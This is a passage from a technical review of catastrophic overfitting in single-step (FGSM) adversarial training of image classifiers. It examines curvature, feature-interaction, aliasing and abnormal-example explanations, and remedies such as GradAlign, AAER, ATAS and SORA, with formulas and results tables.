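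If curvature is what disables FGSM, it should rise before robustness falls. The planted-data runs show this order, but only at the scale of epochs. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked FGSM training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images batch by batch. They measured the cosine between the gradient at the start of the attack and the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training already computes. This cosine and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825.

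A lead of 50 batches is short, but the order is right. Teymourian and colleagues also illustrate a stage just before the collapse when the loss is already non-linear between the clean and attacked images but the network still classifies that region correctly. This agrees with the idea that non-linearity develops first and the network's errors follow. It does not show what made the loss non-linear, since these runs contained no planted features.

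Part of the shortcut idea is still disputed. A shortcut should make it easier for the network to reduce its training loss, but Pan found that the collapsed weights had no lower loss than a robust running average of the weights. Pan attributes the collapse to drift instead.

### Images that do not overlap with the patterns

The most direct test of the claim that features raise curvature changes the photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed everything in each photograph that overlapped with the patterns, and only then planted a pattern:

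$$\tilde{x}^{\perp} = P_{\perp}(x) + \beta\,v(y).$$

Here $P_{\perp}$ is a projection that removes the image's components along all ten patterns. For the left–right pattern, this makes the two halves of the photograph equally bright on average, so the only left–right difference in average brightness is the one the experimenters then add.

FGSM training then did not collapse at any combination they tried, including the pattern strengths that had caused a collapse before. The budgets ranged from 2/255 to 8/255, and the pattern strengths went up to about 10/255. The network used only the photograph when the pattern was weaker than the budget, and only the pattern when it was stronger.

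At a strength of 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, curvature stayed low throughout under both FGSM and PGD. The accuracy of the linear probes also stayed low, so neither network had learned much about the photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that the interaction between the two kinds of feature was the true cause of the collapse on the planted images.

The runs at 8/255 are especially surprising because plain FGSM training collapses at that perturbation size even on the original photographs. The projection removes only ten of an image's 3,072 dimensions, but these are low-frequency directions, which carry much of the variation in natural images. Removing them evidently made training more stable whether or not the network used the planted pattern.

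### What the projection changes

Removing the overlap has a side effect, because it also changes how robust the pattern is on its own. Let $o$ be the average overlap between a photograph and the pattern for its class, positive if they agree. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can reduce the pattern's total contribution to

$$r = \beta-\varepsilon+o.$$

If $r$ is positive, a classifier that uses only this pattern's average is still correct. The table gives $r$ for three photographs with different overlaps, in units of 1/255, at a budget of 6.

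| Pattern strength | Overlap −4 | Overlap 0 | Overlap +4 | After projection, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| 8 | −2 | +2 | +6 | +2 |
| 12 | +2 | +6 | +10 | +6 |

On the unprojected photographs, a pattern of strength 8 survives the attack on two of the three images. It remains useful under attack, but the network needs other information for the third. After projection, the pattern survives on all three. A pattern of strength 4 survives on one image before projection and on none afterwards.

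Without overlap, a pattern is therefore either sufficient for every image or useless under attack, depending only on whether $\beta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. This matches the two outcomes in the experiment. But it means the projection removes both the overlap and the need to combine features, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these changes kept the curvature low.

At a strength of 8/255, the projected dataset is also much easier, which could itself explain the low curvature. One linear rule classifies all the images robustly, so the network can reach a low loss under attack without learning anything complicated. Curvature might stay low on any problem this easy, whatever happens to its features.

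Varying the pattern's strength from image to image while keeping the overlap at zero would separate the effect of overlap from the effect of needing information from the photographs. Some images would have a pattern stronger than the budget and others a weaker one, so the network would again need the photographs. If training still collapsed, overlap would matter only because it makes the network need that additional information.

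The random patterns from the earlier experiments typically overlap with a photograph by only about 1/255, but training on them still collapsed when their strength $\beta$ was close to the budget $\varepsilon$. According to the formula, an overlap this small matters only when $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are within about 1/255 of each other. A pattern near the budget would then be sufficient for some images but not others. This fits the idea that partial usefulness matters more than a large overlap.

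### A problem where a robust rule must compute a parity

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also proved that robustness can require a more non-linear rule than accuracy does. The proof uses an artificial problem in which each example consists of a number $t$ and several bits. The parity of the bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

In a small version with two bits and a budget of 0.1, the label and the parity are independent of each other and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together they determine the range of $t$:

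| Parity of the bits | Label | Range of t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 to −0.2 |

A linear rule that outputs 1 when $t$ is positive is right on every clean example, except when $t$ is exactly zero. Under attack, it fails on half of the examples. If $t = 0.05$, for example, a change of 0.1 moves $t$ to −0.05. The examples in the last two rows are too far from zero for the attack to change the sign of $t$.

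Parity alone is no better than guessing, since it agrees with the label in the first two rows and disagrees in the last two. The two features together allow a robust rule, which outputs 1 if $t$ is above 0.1, 0 if $t$ is below −0.1, and the parity in between. The attack cannot change the parity, because a bit that moves by 0.1 still rounds to its original value. It also cannot move the outer examples into the middle range, except to its exact endpoint.

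Any perfectly robust rule must compute the parity of the two bits when $t = 0$. If the parity is 1, an attacker can reach the input from an example in the first row, so the rule must answer 1. If the parity is 0, the attacker can reach it from an example in the second row, so the rule must answer 0.

No linear score can do this. With two bits $a$ and $b$, a linear score $s(a,b)$ always satisfies

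$$s(0,0)+s(1,1)=s(0,1)+s(1,0).$$

The inputs on the left have parity 0 and must have negative scores, while those on the right have parity 1 and must have positive scores, so the two sums cannot be equal. Adding a product term lets a polynomial equal the parity, as $a+b-2ab$ does. For the parity of $k$ bits, the polynomial needs degree $k$.

In the full theorem, the $k$ relevant bits are hidden among $p$ bits, for any $k$ smaller than $p$ and any budget below 0.5. A threshold on one coordinate is enough for accuracy, and an efficient algorithm can learn a robust rule of degree $k$. The algorithm estimates the threshold, keeps the training examples closest to it, and solves a system of linear equations to find the relevant bits.

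This shows that such problems exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them, or that a neural network trained by gradient descent learns similarly to the algorithm. The algorithm uses the known structure of the artificial problem, and no one knows the equivalent structure for photographs.

The theorem also measures non-linearity differently from the experiments, and a high-degree rule isn't necessarily highly curved within the perturbation budget. In the small example, $a+b-2ab$ has a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 2. If an attacker changes each bit by 0.1, the curvature term is at most $\tfrac12\times2\times0.02 = 0.02$, while the two answers differ by 1. The parity is therefore almost linear around each example, even though it is non-linear across the bits' full range. FGSM fails because of curvature near individual images, and the theorem does not prove that robustness requires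 such curvature.

The results of PGD training support the same distinction. The PGD-trained network also combined the pattern with the photograph, but its curvature levelled off at about a hundredth of the final FGSM value. Combining features may require some extra curvature, but evidently not enough to make a one-step attack fail. The explosion in curvature under FGSM depends on the attack failing to restrain the curvature once it starts to rise.

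### Features as the reason for curvature

In this account, as in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, high curvature is the immediate cause of the collapse. The features are a proposed reason why training moves the network towards a highly curved loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had partly answered this when they found that a single edge-detecting filter made a small network non-linear. They identified which part of the network was responsible, while the feature account concerns how the non-linearity helps during training. The two could be connected, since an edge detector extracts detail from photographs, and a network that needs more information under attack might well learn one. Neither set of experiments tested this connection.

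GradAlign prevents the collapse by penalizing non-linearity, so non-linearity is probably a necessary step, as both explanations hold. But the penalty should work equally well whether the non-linearity comes from combining features, from a quirk of the network or from chance changes in the weights. Evidence that features are the source has to come from changing the data. The planted patterns provide that evidence, but only for one artificial feature per class. Adding them raised the curvature at a budget where FGSM training on the original photographs stays stable.

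## Does the feature account hold for unmodified images?

Nobody knows which features of ordinary photographs might have the same effect as the planted patterns. But researchers can remove one kind of content from the images, or keep the network from using it, and see whether FGSM training still collapses. They can also check whether collapse develops the same way on unmodified images as on images with planted patterns.

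### Removing fine detail

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied a low-pass filter to CIFAR-10 images. The filter removes patterns that change quickly from pixel to pixel and keeps those that change slowly, so a photograph loses fine texture but stays recognisable. FGSM training at 8/255 reached 47.0% robust accuracy on the filtered images and 0.0% on the originals. Ten-step PGD training reaches about 50% on the originals.

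Filtering made little difference to PGD training, so robust networks evidently don't need much of the deleted detail. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) found similar evidence by splitting clean images into high-frequency and low-frequency parts. A normally trained network assigned high probabilities to both parts, but adversarially trained networks were much less confident about the high-frequency one. Fine detail therefore behaves as useful but non-robust features should. It helps a network that faces no attack, and adversarial training teaches the network to ignore most of it.

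At 16/255, however, filtering did not help, although ten-step PGD training still reaches about 33% there.

The feature account could still explain this failure, because the budget determines which features are robust. At the larger budget, coarse patterns that pass through the filter might do what fine ones do at 8/255. If so, a stronger filter should work at 16/255, provided it leaves enough of the photograph to classify. Without such a test, the account fits the results equally well whether the filter works or fails.

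The success of low-pass filtering at 8/255 is also limited evidence, because that budget is only slightly above the largest at which plain FGSM training stays stable. In the planted experiments, removing the photographs' overlap with the patterns also kept training stable at 8/255, even though this deletes coarse content and leaves most of the fine detail. If deleting either kind of content can stabilise training, the low-pass result does not show that fine detail in particular is the cause.

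### The aliasing account

Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, had already linked catastrophic overfitting to high frequencies, but they attributed it to the network's design. Image networks repeatedly shrink their internal maps of an image, usually by keeping every second value in each direction. Any pattern too fine for the smaller grid then turns into a false coarse one, an effect called aliasing.

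If a row of values alternates between +1 and −1, keeping every second value can give only +1s, which looks like uniform brightness. Shifting the row by one position before sampling gives only −1s. A faint checkerboard added by an attacker could therefore reach the later layers as a change in the brightness of a whole region, and a tiny shift could reverse the sign of that change. Avoiding this requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency in the map.

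Grabinski and colleagues measured aliasing during FGSM training and found that it increased when the network collapsed. Their remedy replaces the usual shrinking step. For a 32 × 32 map, it computes the frequency components, keeps the 16 × 16 block with the lowest frequencies, and converts that block back into a 16 × 16 map. This deletes the pattern in the alternating row before it can turn into a different one. Earlier methods blur the map first, which weakens the high frequencies but doesn't completely remove them.

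They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 300 epochs with different ways of shrinking the maps:

| Shrinking method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.81% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, training stopped early | 82.88% | 11.82% | 3.76% |
| Blurring | 86.24% | 1.33% | 0.06% |
| Learned blurring | 90.35% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| Wavelets | 85.02% | 12.13% | 5.92% |
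| Frequency cropping | 84.81% | 38.41% | 36.69% |

Only frequency cropping prevented the collapse. It also did so in a WideResNet-28-10, with 39.48% accuracy under PGD, and increased training time by about a quarter. The method adds little robustness without adversarial training, where it raised PGD accuracy at a budget of 1/255 from 7.15% to 10.00%. Its benefit at 8/255 therefore comes from preventing the collapse of adversarial training.

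Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the FGSM experiment with this kind of anti-aliasing network and got 45.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, but 0.0% at 16/255. The low-pass filter removes fine detail before it reaches the network, and frequency cropping removes it inside the network. Both work at the smaller budget and fail at the larger one, so they may well prevent the collapse for the same reason. Aliasing could be one way that fine features cause the collapse, in which case the two accounts are compatible.

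Grabinski and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that aliasing is the cause. In one variant, they kept the frequency cropping but added the ordinarily shrunk map to its output, which brought back the aliased signal. PGD accuracy was 38.30%, almost the same as without the added map. They were testing whether the discarded detail would improve accuracy, and concluded that it wasn't worth the extra computation. But the result also shows that a network can receive aliased signals throughout training and stay robust, perhaps because it also receives a clean low-frequency signal.

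The increase in aliasing at the collapse doesn't settle the question either, because a collapsed network would produce more aliasing whatever had caused its collapse. Such a network reacts strongly to fine patterns, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's edge-detecting filter did.

### Masks, fixed noise and transformers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, changed the images more crudely, by setting a random selection of each image's pixels to zero before computing the FGSM perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, masking 30% of the pixels gave 48.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 51.9% for ten-step PGD training. With masks of up to 20%, the network still collapsed, but near the end of training.

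In a further experiment, each image kept the same mask in every epoch. Training collapsed with a 30% mask, but masks of 40% and 50% both gave 47.2%. Starting the attack on each image from one fixed noise pattern also prevented the collapse and gave 45.2%. A one-time change to the dataset can therefore prevent the collapse, without new randomness each epoch. This supports the general idea that the outcome depends on the images.

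Masking complicates the high-frequency explanation, though. Scattered black pixels have sharp edges, so masking adds a lot of fine detail. If fine detail were harmful in itself, training on masked images should collapse sooner, but masking helps. A plausible explanation is that filters, noise and masks all help by weakening faint patterns that predict the class. The black pixels are unrelated to the class and probably make those patterns harder to detect. But masking also makes classification harder, which could delay collapse for other reasons.

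A larger difficulty for an explanation based only on data is that the outcome can change with the network. Li and colleagues used plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 to train a small vision transformer, which first cuts the image into separate patches. It did not collapse at 8/255 or even at 16/255. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, lose all their robustness on the same photographs.

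Li and colleagues suspected that the overlap between neighbouring filter positions was responsible, so they made the first layer of a PreAct ResNet-18 move its filters two pixels at a time instead of one, and removed a later downsampling step to compensate. The network stayed robust, with 47.2% accuracy under PGD. This result also fits poorly with the aliasing account. The change moves downsampling to the start of the network, where the image still has all its fine detail, so one would expect at least as much aliasing as before, although Li and colleagues did not measure it. Replacing ReLU with smoother functions also stabilised training, as the curvature view would predict.

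A defender of the feature account can reply that whether a feature is easy to learn depends on the network. In their workshop paper, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define simple and complex features by the network's inductive biases, and link the collapse to the combination of the data, the attack and the course of training. A pattern that a convolutional network learns quickly might be hard for a transformer to learn. But this reply makes the account difficult to test on photographs unless someone can predict which patterns a given network will learn easily.

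### Comparing ordinary and planted collapses

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues offered two further parallels to support extending their account from planted to natural features. The first is that the curvature of the loss rises in the same two phases on unmodified CIFAR-10 images as on images with planted features. It increases early, while the network is becoming robust, and then much more sharply at the collapse. Any account in which FGSM fails through non-linearity would predict the second phase. The early rise is more informative because it shows that ordinary adversarial training also makes the loss more curved well before the collapse, but it does not show that the network was combining easy and hard features at the time.

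The second parallel is that GradAlign and N-FGSM also prevent the collapse on planted data, if they are stronger than the original images require. This suggests that planted and ordinary collapses both occur through the loss becoming non-linear. The need for stronger settings suggests that a planted pattern affects training much as a larger budget would. At larger budgets on ordinary images, GradAlign fails if its penalty is too weak, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM also collapses when the budget is large enough. But the success of these methods reveals little about what made the loss non-linear, on either planted or ordinary images.

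*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* measures the loss of shared features after a collapse, which parallels the last link in the proposed chain. For each class, it calculates how much each feature in the second-to-last layer contributes to that class's score on attacked images. It then sums the positive cosine similarities between these lists of contributions for all pairs of classes. With standard multi-step training at 8/255, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust. By the end of training it had fallen to 9.0, although robust accuracy was still 42.5%. After catastrophic overfitting, it was 2.1.

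Normally trained networks also have low totals, so the collapsed network resembles them in this respect, as it did in the planted experiments. But the collapsed network's total comes from attacked images, nearly all of which it misclassifies, so some of the drop may occur because the attack disrupts the features.

PGD is enough to reveal a collapse on ordinary images, but it did not expose the weakness of networks trained on ImageNet-100 with planted patterns. AutoAttack did. These networks may have masked their gradients so thoroughly that even a multi-step attack failed, a problem AutoAttack handles better. Whatever the reason, planted patterns can produce a collapse that is harder to detect than the one they were meant to reproduce. Anyone who repeats the experiment on larger images and measures robustness with PGD alone could miss it.

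### Can cause, or does cause?

The experiments with planted features do not establish whether catastrophic overfitting on unmodified images has the same cause. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mostly word their claim cautiously, writing that catastrophic overfitting "can be a consequence" of interacting features. They omit the "can" when they summarize the mechanism, though they introduce it as a plausible explanation.

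A similar argument followed the earlier work on non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues say that datasets play a role in adversarial examples, but that they never meant to claim datasets were the only factor. It is equally defensible to claim that datasets play a role in catastrophic overfitting. The stronger claim, that features of this kind cause the collapse on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, needs evidence from those datasets.

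One obstacle is that planted patterns predict the class perfectly, and no single natural feature is likely to do so. A network that relied only on a feature matching the label on 60% of images could be at most 60% accurate, yet collapsed networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classify about 85% of clean images correctly. The natural counterpart of a planted pattern would therefore have to be a large collection of non-robust features that together predict the class well. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment shows that such collections exist.

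It is less clear that such a collection would be easy to learn. When a pattern is planted in the data, the network learns it early and returns to it later. If the same thing happened on unmodified images, there would be no obvious reason for clean accuracy to rise during the collapse, but it does. The network may instead be learning non-robust features that the attack had kept it from using, which would change the first step of the proposed chain but leave the rest intact.

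The other obstacle is that nobody has isolated a feature of unmodified images that causes the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reply that synthetic changes are standard practice because natural features are hard to separate. That justifies the method but doesn't supply the missing evidence. The closest candidate is still the edge-detecting filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in their one-layer network. It fits well with the low-pass result and with another finding by Li and colleagues, that a penalty on the first layer's weights prevents the collapse and gives 46.9% robust accuracy. But the filter is a detector, not a feature of the images, and no experiment has tied it to a particular pattern that predicts the class.

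Later work has mostly looked for the cause elsewhere. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) sorts the training examples into types and studies how their losses change. He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the network learns information carried by the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern determines the network's answer. If both groups are right, the easily learned feature need not be in the photographs.

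A more direct test of the feature account would remove only the fine detail that predicts the class, and compare the result with removing an equal amount of fine detail that doesn't. If the account is correct, the first change should prevent the collapse and the second should not. The test would be most convincing well above 8/255, where small changes to FGSM training no longer prevent the collapse.

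## Abnormal adversarial examples, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can study which training images drive catastrophic overfitting without knowing which features of photographs cause it. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* sorted images by the size of their gradients. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, singled out images on which the attack lowers the loss it should raise. They argued that training on these images turns a slight distortion of the network into a sudden loss of robustness.

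### Images with large gradients

To sort the images, the researchers first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs using random-start FGSM at 8/255, and this run did not collapse. They measured the length of each image's gradient in every epoch and ranked the images by its average over the run. They then trained new networks on the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest gradients, and others on the same percentages of images with the largest. All the networks received the same number of weight updates, and every subset contained the ten classes in nearly equal proportions.

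None of these networks collapsed with an attack step of 10/255, and the large-gradient groups failed early only at longer steps. In a further run, the researchers used all the images and a step of 14/255 to provoke a collapse. The loss first became distorted around the tenth of the images with the largest gradients, where it peaked in the middle of the budget instead of at the edge.

Training only on these images may cause catastrophic overfitting sooner because they are hard to classify, rather than because their gradients are long. The gradient vanishes as the network's predicted probability for the correct class approaches 1, so selecting images with a long average gradient partly selects images that are hard to classify.

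The remedy, called ATAS, gives each image its own step size,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}},$$

where $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient length. On CIFAR-10, $c$ is 0.01 and $\gamma/c$ is 16/255, so an image with a gradient of length 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and one with a gradient of length 0.03 gets 4/255. The researchers tried these steps with random starts in a WideResNet-28-10, a network in which the fixed-step version loses all its robustness. It did not collapse, although its average step of 10.8/255 was longer than the fixed step of 8/255. What mattered was evidently how the method distributed the steps among images, since it did not shorten them overall.

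The full version of ATAS is harder to interpret because it also starts each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation. This starting point alone kept the WideResNet robust, with 46.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the adaptive steps raised this to 48.7%. In a later test, Teymourian and colleagues measured only 8.9% accuracy under PGD-10 at a budget of 16/255, whereas the original paper reports about 21% under the stronger AutoAttack. The difference may be due to their tying the maximum step size to the budget, which would make it 32/255 here instead of 16/255.

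### When the attack lowers the loss

Lin, Yu and Liu defined their abnormal examples by what the attack does to the loss. Let $\eta$ be the random start and $\delta = \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))$ the attack step. The resulting example is abnormal if

$$L(\theta, x+\eta+\delta, y) < L(\theta, x+\eta, y),$$

and normal otherwise. The gradient points uphill at the starting point, so a short enough step in this direction always raises the loss. On an abnormal example, the loss must therefore rise at first and then fall below its initial level before the step ends.

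Under this definition, an example can be abnormal whether or not the network classifies it correctly. Decision-boundary distortion requires the network to classify both ends of the step correctly and misclassify a point between them, whereas it can misclassify an abnormal example at both ends, or at neither. The bent curve used earlier to illustrate distortion has the same score at both ends, so it lies on the border between normal and abnormal.

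The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. Before the collapse, the network is slightly distorted around a few images, and FGSM overshoots on them. Training then lowers the loss at the end of the step, where it is already low, but not the higher loss partway along the step. This increases the distortion around these images and around others, so more examples become abnormal. A larger share of the next batch then makes the distortion worse.

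### The evidence at 16/255

Lin and colleagues tested this on a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 16/255. The network collapsed in epoch 9. A few abnormal examples existed before then, and plots from epoch 8 show a more irregular loss surface around them than around normal examples. The table shows how three quantities grew relative to their levels before the collapse. The scores are the network's raw class outputs, before it converts them to probabilities.

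| Quantity | At the onset | Soon after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of abnormal examples | 19 times | about 66 times |
| Average drop in their loss | 17 times | 43 times |
| Squared change in their scores | 13 times | about 62 times |

During epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches, while the number of abnormal examples per batch rose from 0 to 70 in a nearly mirror-image curve.

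The change in scores grew one epoch later among normal examples than among abnormal ones. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign that the abnormal examples are the main source of the distortion. However, an epoch is a coarse unit for an event that takes 18 batches. The comparison also involves a selection effect. An example counts as abnormal because the loss around it is distorted, so any distortion will show up in that group first, whatever caused it.

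The collapse itself would also cause much of the surge. When a collapsed network misclassifies a clean image and the perturbation corrects the error, the loss usually falls, which makes the example abnormal by definition.

In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked batch by batch, the share of abnormal examples rose only after the gradients had begun to change and FGSM and PGD accuracy had separated. These examples could have sped up a collapse that was already under way, but they are unlikely to have started it.

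Lin and colleagues report that abnormal examples also occur in multi-step training, and they infer that networks trained this way have irregular points too. A few abnormal examples are therefore not enough to start the circle. Multi-step training might break the circle because later attack steps can move back towards the higher loss that a single step misses.

The most direct test was to train on only the normal examples, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The delay fits the claim that training on abnormal examples speeds up the distortion, but the eventual collapse shows that the distortion can grow without them. Lin and colleagues argue that dropping the abnormal examples removes a harmful influence but does not make the network smoother.

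### A penalty in three parts

They therefore kept the abnormal examples and added a penalty, Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization (AAER). For a batch of $m$ images of which $n$ are abnormal, it is

$$\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,A+\lambda_3\max(D_{\text{abn}}-D_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big).$$

$A$ is the average amount by which the attack lowers the loss of the abnormal examples. $D_{\text{abn}}$ is the average squared distance that the attack moves their scores, and $D_{\text{norm}}$ is the same average for the normal examples. Because of the maximum, the penalty pushes $D_{\text{abn}}$ down to about $D_{\text{norm}}$, but no lower.

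At 16/255, the weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ were 1, 7 and 3.25. Suppose that 5 images in a batch of 100 are abnormal, that their loss falls by 0.4 on average, and that the squared score changes are 6 for abnormal and 2 for normal examples. The penalty is then $0.05\times(7\times0.4+3.25\times4) = 0.79$. If 60 images were abnormal and the averages stayed the same, the penalty would be 9.48, so it rises sharply when the number of abnormal examples surges.

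Lin and colleagues trained networks at 16/255 with every combination of the three parts:

| Parts of the penalty | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 75.14% | 0.00% |
| Loss drop only | 77.22% | 0.00% |
| Score change only | 13.61% | 9.77% |
| Number and loss drop | 76.19% | 0.00% |
| Number and score change | 56.65% | 23.29% |
| Loss drop and score change | 16.68% | 12.56% |
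| All three | 64.56% | 23.87% |

The number of abnormal examples could hardly have worked as a penalty on its own. Because it is a count, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same, so it gives gradient descent no direction. In the formula, it scales the other two parts so that the penalty is weak while abnormal examples are rare. Without this scaling, the score term severely reduced clean accuracy.

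The failure of the loss-drop term is a bigger problem for the theory. An example is abnormal because its loss drops, yet penalizing that drop did not prevent the collapse, with or without the count term. Every network that kept any robustness was trained with the term that limits how far the scores move. AAER may therefore work mainly by making the network's scores change less steeply around distorted images, and only indirectly by making the examples normal again.

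Limiting score changes on all images does not seem to be enough, however. Lin and colleagues also tried adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes the difference between clean and attacked scores for every image. Combined with random-start FGSM, it gave 46.59% PGD accuracy at 8/255 but 0.02% at 12/255. This suggests that targeting abnormal examples helps, but the two penalties also differed in strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting.

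### Cost and results

AAER adds little computation because it reuses the perturbation that training has already generated and needs no further gradients with respect to the image. The table shows results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after 30 epochs, averaged over three seeds. The PGD columns use 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 32/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
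|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 46.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0 |
| FGSM, random start, with AAER | 46.1% | 23.9% | 10.6% | 17.0% | 11.2 |
| N-FGSM | 47.9% | 27.1% | 8.3% | 19.1% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 48.3% | 28.2% | 13.0% | 20.2% | 11.2 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.8% | 27.9% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 36.1 |
| Multi-step PGD | 50.7% | 29.3% | 16.1% | 22.3% | 59.1 |

The AAER penalty clearly prevents the collapse of random-start FGSM, even at 32/255. It also did so with plain FGSM, and in a WideResNet-34 at 8/255, where it raised PGD accuracy from 0% to 47.6%. But at 16/255, random-start FGSM with AAER is about three points behind N-FGSM, which uses no penalty. Adding AAER to N-FGSM gains about one point at that budget, less than the variation between N-FGSM runs. The larger gain at 32/255 probably comes from preventing a collapse, since N-FGSM's accuracy there had a standard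 deviation of nearly eight points.

The method also needs tuning. With N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, the best $\lambda_3$ rose from 0.15 at 8/255 to 1.5 at 16/255. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, training collapsed when $\lambda_3$ was 2.25 but not when it was 3.25.

Teymourian and colleagues found worse problems on PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. With the recommended settings for 8/255, N-FGSM with AAER had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. They then tried ten combinations of penalty weights and reached at most 32.6% under PGD-10. Six of the ten networks classified every image as the most common class. A penalty that prevents the collapse on one dataset can be too weak or far too strong on another, even with the same definition of an abnormal example.

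### How much bending makes an example abnormal

A second-order model shows how abnormal examples relate to curvature. Suppose that the attack moves every pixel value by $t$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, and approximate the change in the loss by

$$gt-\tfrac{1}{2}ht^2 .$$

Here $g$ is the slope at the start, which equals $\sum_i|g_i|$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The number $h = -p^\top H p$ measures how fast the slope falls along the way, where $p$ is the vector of signs and $H$ is the Hessian.

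The slope after a step of $t$ is $g - ht$, so for positive $h$ the loss peaks at $t = g/h$. If $h > g/\varepsilon$, this peak lies inside the budget, and a smaller step is a stronger attack than the full one. The full step changes the loss by $\varepsilon(g - h\varepsilon/2)$. If $h > 2g/\varepsilon$, this change is negative and the example is abnormal.

Take $g = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, which is close to 8/255. The two thresholds are then about 333 and 667.

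| h | Strongest step | Change in loss there | Change in loss at the full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 500 | 0.02 | +0.10 | +0.075 |
| 800 | 0.0125 | +0.0625 | −0.06 |

At $h = 500$, the example is still normal, but the full step has only a quarter of the effect that a straight line predicts. An attack can therefore weaken a lot before any example becomes abnormal. This would explain why the number of abnormal examples is a late sign of trouble in Teymourian and colleagues' run.

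In this model, an abnormal example requires the loss to bend downwards in the direction of the attack. The sign vector of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of 3,072, so $h = 800$ corresponds to a curvature of only −0.26 per unit of squared length. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tracked a different quantity, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which measures upward bending and could be high or low at the same time.

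In a ReLU network, the exact Hessian cannot show this bending, because the cross-entropy loss is convex within each region where the network is linear. The loss can turn from rising to falling only where the step crosses a boundary between these regions, so $h$ has to be an average over the whole step, computed from the slopes at its two ends.

Downward bending explains how FGSM overshoots, but not why the network is vulnerable in other directions. For PGD to succeed when no point on the FGSM line is adversarial, as in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's timeline, the loss must bend upwards in directions that cannot be identified from the gradient at the starting point. GradAlign penalizes both kinds of bending because both make the loss less linear, but the definition of an abnormal example covers only downward bending.

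Teymourian and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why the ZeroGrad method helps. ZeroGrad leaves pixel values unchanged if their gradients are very small. Changing such a value barely increases the loss to first order, but it can still contribute to the second-order (curvature) term, so leaving it unchanged makes an abnormal example less likely.

### Choosing the step from two gradients

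Their own method, SORA, estimates the best step from the quadratic model. Let $\nabla$ be the gradient before an attack step of size $\alpha$ and $\nabla'$ the gradient after it. The ratio of the slopes at the two ends is

$$r = \frac{p^\top \nabla'}{\|\nabla\|_1}, \qquad\text{and the peak is at}\qquad \alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}.$$

In the example with $h = 500$, the slope falls from 10 to −5 over the full step, so $r = -0.5$ and $\alpha^* = 0.03/1.5 = 0.02$, as in the table. With $h = 800$, it falls to −14, so $r = -1.4$ and $\alpha^* = 0.0125$. In this model, an example is abnormal exactly when $r$ is below −1. If $r$ is 1 or more, the loss does not bend downwards and the model gives the longest allowed step.

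Training already computes nearly everything this estimate needs. FGSM uses the first gradient, and the backward pass that updates the weights also gives the second if it continues to the input. The second gradient comes too late to change the step for that batch, so SORA applies the estimate to the next one. It also smooths the ratio over many batches and replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, for stability. The result, capped at twice the budget, is the upper limit on the step size. For each pixel value, SORA draws a separate step size between zero and that limit.

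At 8/255, the cap is about 0.063. The limit starts to shrink when the average ratio falls below about 0.68, meaning the slope has lost a third of its initial value over the step. SORA therefore reacts well before the typical example becomes abnormal. Unlike ATAS, it uses one limit for all images, because Teymourian and colleagues regard the collapse as affecting the whole dataset at once.

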